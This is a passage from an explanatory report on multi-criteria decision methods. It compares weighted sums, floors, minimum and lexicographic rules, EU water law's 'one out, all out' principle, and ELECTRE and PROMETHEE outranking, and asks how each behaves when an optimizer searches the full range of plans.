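| 3 | 55, 75, 30, 75 | 3 | 3 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| 4 | 100, 100, 10, 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 (tied) | 3 |

Three different options rank first, depending on the method. Option 1 ranks first under two methods despite having the worst possible score on the first attribute. Option 3, which has no score below 30, ranks first only under compromise programming.

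The disagreement between global and local scaling is avoidable. Martin and Mazzotta dispute the British manual's position that the two should produce the same ranking, but they keep the weights equal when the ranges change. Setting each weight in proportion to the share of the full range that the options cover gives weights of about 0.32, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.24. Option 4 then scores 63 under local scaling and option 1 scores 60, so option 4 wins under both methods, as the manual says it should. Adjusting the weights in this way does not settle the choice between options 3 and 4, which depends on how much unevenness the decision makers will accept.

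Martin and Mazzotta then re-analysed a published study of land use in the Kgalagadi District of southern Botswana. It compared communal grazing, private cattle ranches, private game ranches and wildlife management areas on 14 indicators, such as firewood, groundwater and the diversity of wild animals. With equal weights, global and local scaling put communal grazing first, while the other two methods put wildlife management areas first. Communal grazing did better on seven indicators and wildlife areas on four, but the wildlife areas' scores were more balanced.

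The four methods agreed almost completely when they used weights from the original study. Under the weights that stakeholders had given, all four produced the same complete ranking, with communal grazing first. Five more sets of weights, from the study's sensitivity tests, gave another 20 rankings, and communal grazing came first in 19 of them. The choice of formula therefore mattered much less than the equal-weights comparison suggested, at least for which of the four options came first. We can't tell from these results which formula matched what people in the district wanted, because nobody asked them to compare whole options.

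### Weights far from the levels people considered

An optimizer can apply weights to outcomes far outside the range used to elicit them. Suppose a stakeholder's preferences follow the Bochum formula, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and γ = 0.2. At the even split, (50, 50), the stakeholder would give up 1.5 units of river health for one more unit of supply, which is the same rate as in V. An analyst who asks only about that point will conclude that V is correct. The next table compares the two functions along the straight frontier.

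| Plan (w, r) | Stakeholder's trade-off rate | V | Stakeholder's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 60) | 2.1 | 48 | 47 |
| (50, 50) | 1.5 | 50 | 50 |
| (55, 45) | 1.3 | 51 | 51 |
| (90, 10) | 0.3 | 58 | 42 |
| (100, 0) | 0 | 60 | 8 |

Between 40 and 55 units of supply, the two columns of values differ by less than a point. At (90, 10), the stakeholder would give up only about a quarter of a unit of river health for a unit of water, but V still uses a rate of 1.5. The stakeholder's best plan is about (62, 38), whereas maximizing V leads to the dry river.

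Asking about the full range only partly solves the problem. A stakeholder who rates the whole swing from a dry river to a healthy one tells analysts the total value of that swing, but not how the value is spread along it. The last few units before the river dries up could account for most of it. To find out, analysts would have to ask separately about low levels, which they have little reason to do when every option on the list is far above those levels.

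*Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment* (Scholten, Maurer and Lienert, 2017) criticizes applied studies for rarely examining such assumptions. Many use linear value functions by default, and assessments that do not consult stakeholders often also give every objective equal weight. Even studies that allow for uncertain predictions commonly ignore how unsure people are about their own preferences.

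### When people refuse to trade

Some people reject trade-off questions. Baron and Spranca (1997) introduced the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. They asked respondents whether large enough benefits could make actions such as destroying natural forests acceptable. Respondents who ruled out any trade also tended to regard the matter as a moral obligation, to feel angry at the idea of a trade, and to deny that one was necessary. They often considered a small violation as bad as a large one.

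Baron and Spranca suggest that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, whatever the outcome. If so, even a minimum level for river health would represent these values poorly. Someone who thinks it wrong to damage a river at all would object to lowering its health from 90 to 80, but a minimum of 30 would allow it.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people judge others who make such trades. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a child or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the child. When he instead had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Tetlock calls an exchange of a life for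 money a taboo trade-off and a choice between two lives a tragic one. Stakeholders in a public workshop therefore have a reason to refuse a question about a taboo trade-off, whatever they would choose in private, because even considering it could damage their reputation.

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal expresses a real limit. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) challenged people who had called a value absolute to think of cases where the benefits would justify violating it. Many then softened their position. They also became more willing to accept a violation when the harm was small or unlikely. This suggests that many protected values are generalizations that people have not thought through.

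The strongest evidence against a weighted sum comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Adding a material benefit to a deal increased opposition among people who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, the reverse of what any weighted sum predicts. Their opposition fell, however, when the deal included a painful symbolic concession by the other side.

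Stakeholders may also refuse to assign weights for reasons unrelated to sacred values. One of the Bochum stakeholders declined to weight the environmental objectives because, after long experience in the field, they found it hard to make general statements about the chosen attributes. An analyst who recorded this refusal as an absolute environmental limit would have misunderstood it.

Analysts can partly separate these cases by asking about risks and small amounts. A stakeholder who insists that the river must never run dry might still accept a one-in-a-million chance of a single dry day if it secured the town's drinking water. That person's trade-off rate near zero is very steep but finite. Someone who refuses even that chance, after thinking about it in private, may hold a true limit. The evidence suggests that fewer people refuse at this point than at first. Both answers are incompatible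 with the constant trade-off rate in V.

### The case for additive models

Defenders of additive functions can accept most of this and reply that the function only has to pick a good option. Stewart (1996), in *Robustness of Additive Value Function Methods in MCDM*, tested whether it does. He simulated decision makers with known preferences, modelled those preferences imperfectly, and checked how well the chosen options satisfied the true ones. Moderate violations of preferential independence did fairly little harm. Replacing curved value functions with straight lines did more harm, which suggests that analysts should spend their limited time with stakeholders on getting the shape of the curves right.

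Scholten and colleagues found something similar in a real case. They evaluated 13 water supply options for a region near Zurich, for ten stakeholders, using 44 objectives and four future scenarios. They compared five models of varying complexity, some of which left out stakeholders' preferences or uncertainty. The full rankings differed, but the same options came out best in all five models. Those options did well for every stakeholder in every scenario, so almost any sensible formula would have ranked them at the top. In earlier comparisons, different methods sometimes produced the same winner and sometimes didn't.

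Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of weighted sums as objectives for optimizers in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare outcomes of the whole allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list, results after surgery and equity. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to estimate a linear function. They also used large language models to predict people's choices from their earlier answers and written explanations, and none of these methods was more accurate than the linear function.

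They then searched for the allocation policy that maximized the combined function. It achieved 95 per cent of the value that a planner with perfect hindsight could have reached, compared with 66 per cent for current US policy. Both percentages are calculated with the function itself, so they can't reveal a mistake in it. The new policy also beat the current one on nearly every objective, which is stronger evidence of improvement because that comparison barely depends on the weights. In this case, maximizing a weighted sum did not sacrifice most attributes for the sake of one.

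Zilberstein and colleagues defend the linear form with a proof that more general preferences can be much harder to elicit. If the analyst knows only that two people's values never fall when an attribute improves, then in the worst case, finding the outcome with the highest total value for both requires an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For a linear function, the number of comparisons needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of attributes. But many functions lie between these extremes. The power mean used in Bochum needs only one more number than a linear function.

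### Why the defence weakens in an open search

A short list of plans usually covers a small region, where a smooth curved function is close to a straight one. That is why V works so well for the imaginary stakeholder when the planner considers only A, B and C. V and the stakeholder's actual function both rank B first, C second and A third, so the planner chooses the same plan with either. But when the planner can choose from the whole straight frontier, maximizing V leads to (100, 0), which this stakeholder values at 8, compared with 51 for the best plan.

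The optimizer also searches for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the function overrates it. On this frontier, V overrates the dry river more than any other plan. Simulations that average over many ordinary lists of options provide little evidence about such cases, because their options don't come from a search for the function's maximum.

An analyst who replaced V with the power mean would still need to ask stakeholders about extremes. Under that formula, leaving a single unit of water in the river raises the value of the dry-river plan from 8 to 25, which few people would endorse. The γ of 0.2 came from questions about campus energy systems, so applying it to a nearly dry river is an extrapolation too.

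In Bochum, Bergup and colleagues reduced this problem by generating the options before interviewing stakeholders about their preferences. Their computer model produced 691 energy systems, many deliberately pushed towards extremes, with costs up to 30 per cent above the minimum. They used the best and worst levels in this set as the ranges for the interviews. The cheapest system, which an ordinary cost optimizer would have recommended, ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder.

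The planner could also search first, ask the stakeholders about the resulting plan, correct the function and search again. A few rounds would probably suffice for two attributes. But with dozens, each correction can send the optimizer to a different extreme, and the stakeholders may lose patience while the search is still finding plans they have never considered.

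## How do minimum levels and strict priorities decide between options?

A planner who sets a minimum level for river health before the search begins rules out plans that dry up the river, rather than discovering the problem afterwards and correcting the weights. Minimum levels and strict priorities can lead to very different plans, even with only two attributes.

### Floors

An analyst can first reject every option that falls below a minimum level on any criterion, which the Department for Communities and Local Government calls the conjunctive model. The analyst then ranks the remaining options, usually by a weighted sum. An optimizer does the equivalent by maximizing V among the plans with r at least 40.

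On the straight frontier, the allowed plans run from (60, 40) to (0, 100). V still rises with every unit of water moved to the town, so the best allowed plan is (60, 40), with a V of 52. Without the floor, the search reaches a V of 60, so the floor lowers V by 8 points, and each unit added to the floor would lower V by another 0.2.

Those 8 points are a real loss only if V is correct. The imaginary stakeholder with the Bochum formula values the dry river at 8 and the best plan at 51. This person also values (60, 40) at about 51, so a crude floor recovers nearly all the value lost by optimizing the wrong objective. Even a floor of 20, which leads to (80, 20), gives a plan worth 48. The planner needs to know only roughly where to set the floor, not exactly how the stakeholder's preferences change near zero.

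A floor protects only the attribute it applies to. On the frontier that bends inward, √w + √r = 10, a plan that just meets the river-health floor of 40 leaves the town only about 14 units of supply and scores 24. The other end of the allowed range, (0, 100), scores 40, so the search now picks a plan that leaves the town with no water. Adding a floor of 20 for water doesn't help, because no plan on or below this curve meets both floors. Conjunctive screening then rejects every plan and gives no guidance on which floor to relax.

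The floor also creates an abrupt jump between similar options. The plan (61, 39) scores 52.2, slightly more than the winner, but the screen removes it. Above 40, one unit of river health is worth two thirds of a unit of water, but no amount of water can make up for falling just below 40. Few rivers change much between 39 and 40, so this jump seldom matches what anyone wants. It may do no harm on a short list, because few options lie near the floor. But when an optimizer searches the straight frontier and the floor changes the outcome, the chosen plan always lies exactly on the floor, with no margin for a wrong forecast.

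The department also describes a disjunctive model, in which an option passes if it reaches the threshold on at least one of several attributes. An employer might use it to interview anyone who is outstanding in any key skill. The model does not rule out extremes, since (100, 0) passes a test that requires at least 90 on either water or the river.

### The minimum rule

The minimum rule scores an option by its worst attribute, so the planner maximizes the smaller of w and r. On the straight frontier this gives (50, 50), because moving water in either direction lowers w or r. On the inward curve it gives (25, 25), a compromise that no weighted sum can select.

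The rule needs no weights, but it needs comparable scales, so that a level of 50 for water is as good as a level of 50 for the river. Suppose ecologists decide that a river at 50 is as healthy as anyone could want, and rescale river health so that 50 scores 100. The rule then selects (67, 33). The choice of scales now includes the judgement that stakeholders would otherwise have expressed in the weights, and they may not notice it.

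The minimum rule also ignores everything except the worst attribute. It ranks (50, 50) above (49, 100), even though the second plan has 50 more units of river health and only one less unit of water. It ranks (50, 50) and (90, 50) equally, even though the second plan has more water and the same river health. A common fix, called leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst attribute, then the third-worst, and so on. Breaking ties matters most when one attribute stays low under every plan, because the minimum rule may then give every plan the same score.

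### Strict priority

A lexicographic order ranks options as a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The analyst compares all options on the most important attribute and selects the best. If several tie, the analyst compares those on the next attribute, and continues until one option is left or the attributes run out.

If the river comes first, the planner chooses (0, 100), which leaves the town dry. If the town's water comes first, it chooses (100, 0). A strict priority can therefore produce the same extreme plan as the weighted sum. It allows even less compromise, because with the river first, a plan that leaves an extra hundredth of a unit in the river beats one that gives the town 50 more units. Exact ties are rare on finely measured attributes, so the lower priorities seldom affect the choice.

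No numerical score can represent this order when the attributes vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. To see why, suppose that the river comes first and that some function u gives every feasible plan a number, with higher numbers for better plans.

1. Take any river level r below 100. The town can then receive nothing, or as much as 100 − r. The second plan is better, so there is a gap between the two values of u.
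2. Every plan with a healthier river ranks above both of these plans. Its gap therefore lies entirely above theirs, and the gaps for different river levels never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each river level has a fraction of its own.
4. An endless list can include every fraction, but no list can include every real number between 0 and 100. There are not enough fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

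The difficulty disappears if the planner measures only in whole units. The score 101r + w then reproduces the order exactly, because one unit of river health outweighs the largest possible gain in water. With measurements to a hundredth of a unit, the multiplier has to rise to about 10,000, and it grows without limit as measurements become finer. An optimizer can still follow a strict priority on continuous attributes, but it has to find the best achievable river health first and then look for the most water among the plans that achieve it.

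A thresholded lexicographic order gives an attribute priority only up to a set level. If the river comes first up to 40, all plans at or above 40 tie on river health, and the planner picks the one with the most water for the town. On the straight frontier this is (60, 40), the same plan the planner would pick with a floor of 40. The two rules differ when no plan can meet the floor. If a drought leaves only 30 units of water, a floor of 40 excludes every plan, whereas under the thresholded order the planner picks (0, 30) and the town gets nothing. A planner who finds both results unacceptable needs a separate rule for droughts.

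The table compares the plans that each rule selects on the three frontiers.

| Rule | Straight | Bends outward | Bends inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize V | (100, 0) | (83, 55) | (100, 0) |
| Floor of 40 for the river, then V | (60, 40) | (83, 55) | (0, 100) |
| Minimum rule | (50, 50) | (71, 71) | (25, 25) |
| River first | (0, 100) | (0, 100) | (0, 100) |
| River first up to 40, then water | (60, 40) | (92, 40) | (14, 40) |

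On the outward curve, the floor doesn't change the choice, because V already keeps river health at 55. The thresholded order lowers it to 40, because river health above the threshold no longer counts against water. A planner who wants to protect the river and still value improvements above the minimum should therefore apply the threshold first and use V in the second stage.

### When does a pass mark act as a veto?

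Many assessments accept any option whose weighted total reaches a pass mark. This can unintentionally give a single attribute a veto. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the weights k_i add up to 1, and the pass mark is T. An option that scores 0 on attribute i and 1 on every other attribute has a total of 1 − k_i, so it fails if k_i is greater than 1 − T. Otherwise, the option can still pass if its other scores are high enough.

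River health has a weight of 0.4. With a pass mark of 0.7, any criterion weighted above 0.3 has a veto. A plan that leaves the river dry therefore always fails, because even a perfect water supply brings its total to only 0.6. With a pass mark of 0.5, the same plan passes. On a checklist of twenty equally weighted items with a pass mark of 0.8, an option can fail four items completely and still pass. Each item would have a veto only if the pass mark were above 0.95.

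Once the attribute is above zero, higher scores elsewhere can still make up for a low score on it. With a pass mark of 0.7, the river needs a score of 0.25 if the water supply is perfect and 0.55 if the water supply is at 0.8. A floor would require the same river score in both cases.

A pass mark also doesn't change which plan an optimizer picks, because it leaves the ranking of plans the same. On the straight frontier, the dry-river plan has the highest total, 0.6. With a pass mark of 0.5 the search still returns that plan, and with a pass mark of 0.7 no plan passes. A pass mark can stop someone from carrying out the plan, but a floor is needed to make the search return a different one.

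### How analysts set floors

Analysts usually apply minimum levels before weighting, to shorten a long list of options. The department accepts this when the threshold comes from outside the analysis and failing to meet it would normally rule out an option anyway, as with a safety standard. Legal limits often meet both conditions. The EU's Water Framework Directive, a law adopted in 2000 to protect rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater, relies on many such limits. *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* (Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson, 2026) explains that the directive sets maximum concentrations for a list of pollutants, and no member state may raise these limits. Each member state does, however, set its own thresholds for nutrients.

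The department warns against setting thresholds after seeing how the options score. The planner's original short list of A (40, 60), B (55, 45) and C (50, 50) shows why. B wins if the river floor is 45 or less, C wins if it is between 46 and 50, and only A remains if it is between 51 and 60. Anyone who knows the scores can therefore choose the winner while appearing to discuss only the minimum needs of fish.

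The floor can matter even more in an open search, although nobody has a list of scores to exploit. On the straight frontier with a floor of 40, every weight on water above 0.5 leads to (60, 40), and raising the floor to 50 changes the result to (50, 50). For these weights, the floor determines the result, so the stakeholders should debate it at least as carefully as the weights.

Setting the floor first also makes the weighting exercise more reliable. The analyst can then ask about changes in river health from 40 upwards, the only ones the search can use. Stakeholders no longer have to say how much water would make up for a nearly dry river, a question some would refuse to answer.

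The department has little enthusiasm for non-compensatory rules beyond this screening stage. These rules include elimination by aspects, which applies thresholds one attribute at a time, starting with the one likely to remove the most options. The Water Framework Directive, however, uses a rule similar to the minimum rule across the EU.

### "One out, all out" in European water law

The directive sorts surface waters into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. A water body's overall status is the poorer of its ecological and chemical status, and the directive requires at least "good" by 2027. Ecological status depends partly on several groups of organisms. The directive does not specify how to combine these groups, but European Commission guidance from 2005 recommended using the group in the worst condition, a principle known as "one out, all out". Together with the directive's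 requirement, this amounts to the minimum rule with a floor at "good".

Most European waters fail this standard. The European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters in Europe* reports that 39.6 per cent had good ecological status in 2021.

Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, tested how much the "one out, all out" rule contributes to such results. They used data on ten lakes in one Polish river catchment and five groups of organisms: floating algae, algae that grow on surfaces, larger water plants, bottom-dwelling invertebrates and fish. All ten lakes fell short of "good" under the rule. Eight fell short when the classes were averaged, and seven when the average gave less weight to invertebrates, whose index was the least reliable. The three lakes whose result depended on the rule had mixed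 scores.

| | Dąbrowa Wielka | Dąbrowa Mała | Kiełpińskie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating algae | moderate | poor | high |
| Algae on surfaces | good | high | good |
| Larger plants | good | moderate | moderate |
| Invertebrates | moderate | poor | moderate |
| Fish | high | high | high |
| One out, all out | moderate | poor | moderate |
| Average | good | moderate | good |
| Weighted average | good | good | good |

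The lake Dąbrowa Mała has excellent fish and surface algae, but its other algae and its invertebrates are in poor condition. Under the weighted average, the excellent ratings offset the poor ones, so the lake is classed as needing no restoration.

Critics complain that the rule hides progress. If a restoration project raises four groups from bad to good and the fifth stays bad, the lake is still rated "bad". According to Water News Europe's *European river basin organisations plea for revision 'One out all out' principle*, river basin organisations think this discourages action. The Commission conceded, according to The Water Report (2019), that the principle made progress harder to see. But it blamed the failure to meet the directive's goals largely on a lack of money, slow implementation and poor coordination with other policies, not on the law.

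Doorn and colleagues argue that an assessment is misleading if a river close to its goal can get the same result as one far from it, and they want to replace the principle with another method. This is a strong objection to using the worst class as the only measure of progress, but a weaker one to using it to decide whether a lake needs help. An authority can publish the results for all five groups, so people see the improvement, and still require action on the group that fails.

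Measurement error is harder to deal with. Suppose a lake is truly good on all five groups, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly showing a lower class. If the errors are independent, the lake has a 41 per cent chance of failing. With ten tests the chance rises to 65 per cent, although the lake is no worse. An average is less vulnerable because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

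Moe and colleagues simulated 10,000 repeat samples for each group in each lake, at three levels of measurement error. Under "one out, all out", mistakes placed lakes in too low a class much more often than in too high a class, and larger measurement errors made mistakes more common. Under the averages, mistakes were more evenly balanced between the two directions and did not increase significantly with measurement error. But the overall rate of mistakes did not differ significantly between the rules. The simulation treated the class based on the original measurements as correct, so it tested how stable each rule's results were, not whether they matched the true state of the lakes.

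Some of the instability comes from the boundaries between classes. Lake Zarybinek scored 0.39 for floating algae, just below the boundary of 0.4 between "poor" and "moderate". In more than 40 per cent of the simulated samples, this group fell in a different class. Moe and colleagues suggest that authorities could report such a result as probabilities, for example 60 per cent poor and 40 per cent moderate.

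Defenders of "one out, all out" appeal to precaution, because wrongly failing a lake wastes money on restoration, while wrongly passing one leaves it damaged. Damage to one group of organisms may also be a sign that something is wrong with the whole ecosystem, and an average can conceal it. Somebody also has to justify the weights in an average, and could adjust them to get a convenient result. The Commission's guidance allows leaving out the least reliable group before applying the principle, but that group may be the one that most needs protection. In the Polish catchment, all ten lakes still failed when the invertebrates were left out.

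How well the principle works depends on what the tests measure. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) found, from simulations and monitoring data, that the principle gave acceptable results when the groups of organisms tested responded to different pressures and measurements were fairly precise. If fish respond to dams and algae respond to fertilizer, healthy algae are no evidence that the dams are harmless. But extra tests mostly add chances for a false alarm if every group responds to fertilizer. Averaging the groups that respond to the same pressure, then taking the worst result across pressures, would keep the protection with fewer false alarms.

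Such a change would not help waters that are truly below the standard. According to the Council of the EU, more than half of all European water bodies are under exemptions from the directive. For those waters, the terms of the exemption matter more than the floor. The law may also change, since the Commission announced in December 2025 that it would revise the directive. Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026) reports that several environmental organisations filed a formal complaint in September 2026 that the Commission had not gathered the relevant evidence first.

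## How do outranking and vetoes work, and can they guide an open search?

Outranking methods compare options in pairs, whereas a floor applies to each option separately. One option outranks another if enough attributes support the claim that it is at least as good and none counts strongly against that claim. As Bouyssou explains in *Outranking Methods*, these methods began in France in the late 1960s, after analysts ran into practical difficulties with value functions. Bernard Roy developed the best-known family, ELECTRE. Outranking has been applied to the route of a French highway, nuclear waste management in Belgium and water management in Hungary.

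### Votes and vetoes in ELECTRE I

ELECTRE I, which Roy published in 1968, is the oldest and simplest version. To find out whether option x outranks option y, the analyst takes four steps.

1. List the attributes on which x is at least as good as y. These form the concordant coalition.
2. Add up the weights of the coalition and divide by the total weight of all attributes. The result, between 0 and 1, is the concordance index.
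3. Compare the index with a concordance level s, fixed in advance at a half or more. If the index is below s, x does not outrank y.
4. Look at the attributes outside the coalition, each of which has a veto threshold. If x falls short of y by more than the threshold on any of them, x does not outrank y, however high the index.

With s = 1, x must be at least as good as another option on every attribute to outrank it, so outranking is the same as dominance. A lower s or higher veto thresholds allow more options to outrank each other but increase the risk of error.

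The weights in step 2 are votes. In V = 0.6w + 0.4r, the weights set a trade-off rate of 1.5 units of river health per unit of water. In ELECTRE I, water's 0.6 goes to whichever plan has more water, whether the lead is one unit or fifty. Rescaling river health doesn't change the votes, so as long as the veto threshold is converted to the new scale, an analyst can't reverse the ranking by changing a scale and keeping the old weights, the way the planner's assistant did. The exact weights also matter little, because they only determine which coalitions reach s. If three attributes have equal weights and s is 0.6, any two of them form a winning coalition.

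Bouyssou's procedure sets a veto threshold for the river by having stakeholders compare two imaginary plans. The first has a very unhealthy river but is better on everything else, and the second has a very healthy river. If stakeholders accept that the first plan is at least as good as the second, the river needs no veto. If they refuse, the analyst narrows the gap in river health until they accept, then sets the threshold slightly above that gap. Stakeholders thus judge extreme cases directly, which an ordinary weighting exercise can miss.

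Often no option outranks all the others, so after comparing all the pairs, ELECTRE I returns a set of options called the kernel. No member of the kernel outranks another, and every option outside it is outranked by at least one member. Suppose the planner gives water 0.6 of the votes and the river 0.4, with s = 0.6 and a veto threshold of 15 for the river. Plan B (55, 45) then outranks both A (40, 60) and C (50, 50), so the kernel contains only B, which also has the highest V.

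Voting does little with only two attributes, though. Water's weight alone reaches the required level, s = 0.6, so the plan with more water always wins unless the river attribute triggers a veto. If s were any higher, neither attribute would be enough alone, so no plan on the frontier would outrank another. In *ELECTRE Methods*, Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) recommend these methods for decisions with more than five criteria, up to twelve or thirteen.

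They also give an example in which the veto matters. Two options have scores from 0 to 10 on four equally weighted attributes.

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option 1 has the higher average because its three small leads outweigh one large deficit. It also wins three of the four votes. But its deficit of 3.1 on the fourth attribute exceeds the veto threshold of 3, which blocks the conclusion that it is at least as good as option 2. Option 2 has only one vote, so it doesn't outrank option 1 either. The two are therefore incomparable, which differs from a tie, where they would be judged equally good.

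Without a veto, counting votes gives little protection against a disastrous score. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) ranks ten fictitious countries on five indicators. One country has the worst result on both environmental indicators but still comes sixth under two methods that count only which country is better on each indicator, because it beats many others on life expectancy, education and income.

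### ELECTRE III, ELECTRE TRI and PROMETHEE

Later versions allow partial votes. ELECTRE III adds an indifference threshold, below which a difference does not count, and a preference threshold, above which it counts fully. Between the two, it counts in part. Suppose these thresholds are 1 and 2 in the example above. Option 2 trails by 0.8 on the third attribute, which is too little to matter, and by 1.2 on the first two, so it loses a fifth of the votes there. Its concordance index rises from 0.25 to 0.9. ELECTRE III then gives each claim of outranking a credibility between 0 and 1. The credibility equals the concordance index, but it is lower if the objection on some attribute is stronger than the support, and zero if an attribute vetoes the claim. Here it is 0.9 for option 2 over option 1 and zero for the reverse.

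ELECTRE TRI sorts options into ordered categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". It compares each option with fixed profiles that mark the boundaries between categories, so an option's category does not depend on which other options are on the list.

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans and Bertrand Mareschal introduced, lets compensation back in. A preference function for each attribute converts one option's lead over another into a number from 0 to 1. The analyst multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds them to get π(a, b), the strength of preference for a over b. Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, give the net flow of an option among n options as

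φ(a) = 1/(n − 1) × sum over b of [π(a, b) − π(b, a)] = sum of w_k φ_k(a).

Here φ_k(a) is the net flow calculated from attribute k alone. PROMETHEE II ranks options by φ, a weighted sum of these flows, so a high flow on one attribute can make up for a low flow on another, and no attribute has a veto. PROMETHEE I keeps the flows for and against an option separate and can leave a pair of options incomparable, as *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) explains.

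On the planner's straight frontier, PROMETHEE II gives the same extreme result as V. Suppose water and river health have the same preference function. Any gain in water from one plan to another is matched by an equal loss in river health, so the flows for the two criteria are equal and opposite, and the net flow φ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the flow for water. No plan has a higher net flow than (100, 0), whatever the shape of the preference function.

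PROMETHEE can even treat an extreme option more favourably than a weighted sum does. In the example with ten countries, one country had the worst life expectancy, education and income but the best environmental results. A weighted sum ranked it eighth, and PROMETHEE with the same weights ranked it fifth. The preference functions affect such results so strongly that, in one data set, Flachs and De Smet could put any option first by changing only those functions.

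### Cycles

Pairwise votes can form a cycle. Suppose the planner adds a third attribute, affordability, weights all three equally, sets s = 0.6 and compares three hypothetical plans.

| Plan | Water | River | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Q | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| R | 40 | 60 | 50 |

P is better than Q on water and the river, so it has two thirds of the votes and outranks Q. Q is better than R on water and affordability, so Q outranks R. But R is better than P on the river and affordability, so R outranks P. An optimizer that always moves to a plan that outranks the current one would cycle from P to R to Q and back to P forever. A weighted sum with equal weights gives all three plans a score of 50.

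Each winner in this cycle trails the plan it beats by 20 on one attribute. A veto threshold of 15 on every attribute therefore blocks all three outranking claims and leaves P, Q and R incomparable. This removes the cycle, but the planner still can't choose between the plans. With the veto, ELECTRE I returns all three plans, and without it, the method merges the cycle into a single group before finding the kernel.

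Such cycles are the multi-attribute form of the Condorcet paradox, in which majority votes among three or more candidates form a cycle. Figueira and colleagues argue that this is a fact about majorities and that there is no reason to design a method to hide it. They cite a calculation that the paradox occurs half the time with 25 voters and 11 candidates.

### Fishburn's theorem

A better voting rule cannot remove the difficulty. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, calls preferences noncompensatory if the choice between two options depends only on which attributes favour the first and which favour the second, not on the size of the differences. He proves that such preferences are lexicographic, with the attributes in a strict order of priority, if they meet two conditions. They must form a weak order, meaning a single ranking in which ties are possible, and every attribute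 must have at least three strictly ranked levels, such as good, medium and bad.

Suppose water and river health are equally important, so two plans tie whenever one has more water and the other has a healthier river. Then (50, 100) ties with (100, 0), which ties with (0, 50). In a single ranking, (50, 100) must also tie with (0, 50). But (50, 100) is better on both attributes, so it should win. One attribute must therefore outweigh the other.

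If affordability is added as a third attribute, and water outweighs each of the other two individually, then the plan (100, 50, 50) beats (50, 100, 50), since affordability is the same in both. Likewise, (50, 100, 50) beats (0, 100, 100), since the river is the same in both. A single ranking must therefore place (100, 50, 50) above (0, 100, 100), although the second plan is better on two of the three attributes. Water thus outweighs the other two together, however small its lead.

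Anyone who wants to avoid a strict priority order has to give up one of the conditions:

- **The single ranking.** Majority voting treats the attributes equally but allows cycles. Leaving some pairs unranked is not enough by itself. Fishburn proves that strict preferences which are merely transitive are still lexicographic if every conflict between attributes has a winner.
- **The three levels.** If every attribute is either a pass or a fail, counting passes gives a consistent ranking without strict priorities. But the count treats a river at 41 and a river at 90 as equal if the pass mark is 40.
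- **The irrelevance of size.** A weighted sum takes full account of how large each difference is, and so allows compensation. A veto takes account of size in one respect only.

Denis Bouyssou and Marc Pirlot have worked out exactly how little information about the size of differences these methods use. *A characterization of concordance relations* (2004) proves that voting without vetoes distinguishes at most three kinds of difference on an attribute: positive, zero and negative. *An axiomatic analysis of concordance-discordance relations* (2008) shows that a veto splits the negative differences into ordinary and intolerable ones. With a veto threshold of 15, losing one unit of river health counts the same as losing 14, while losing 16 blocks the comparison. Their axioms are statements about preferences that researchers could test on people, though in 2008 they had not yet begun to. The results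 do not cover ELECTRE III or PROMETHEE, which attach a number to each comparison.

### What happens in an open search?

Outranking methods work on finite lists, although Bouyssou notes that their principles can be adapted to infinite sets. The planner can apply ELECTRE I to all 101 whole-unit plans on the straight frontier, again with votes of 0.6 and 0.4, s = 0.6 and a veto threshold of 15 for the river. Each plan outranks every plan with less water, unless the other plan's river is more than 15 units healthier.

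The kernel now contains seven plans: (100, 0), (84, 16), (68, 32), (52, 48), (36, 64), (20, 80) and (4, 96). They range from one that leaves the river dry to one that leaves the town almost dry. No plan outranks (100, 0), because no other plan gives the town more water. If the planner can divide water into arbitrarily small fractions, there is no kernel. The next member after (100, 0) would have to be the plan that gives the town the most water below 85, and no such plan exists, because any amount below 85 can be raised slightly and still be below 85. Letting the veto apply at exactly 15 restores a kernel, but it still includes the plan that leaves the river dry.

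Many optimizers start from one plan, look for a better one nearby, move to it and repeat, without ever comparing all the plans. In this kind of search, a veto may fail to protect the river even if every step obeys it. The following sequence is an invented example with three equally weighted attributes, s = 0.6 and a veto threshold of 15.

| Step | Water | River | Affordability | Equal-weight average |
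|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 51 | 40 | 51 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 52 | 30 | 52 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 53 | 20 | 53 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 54 | 10 | 54 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 36.7 |

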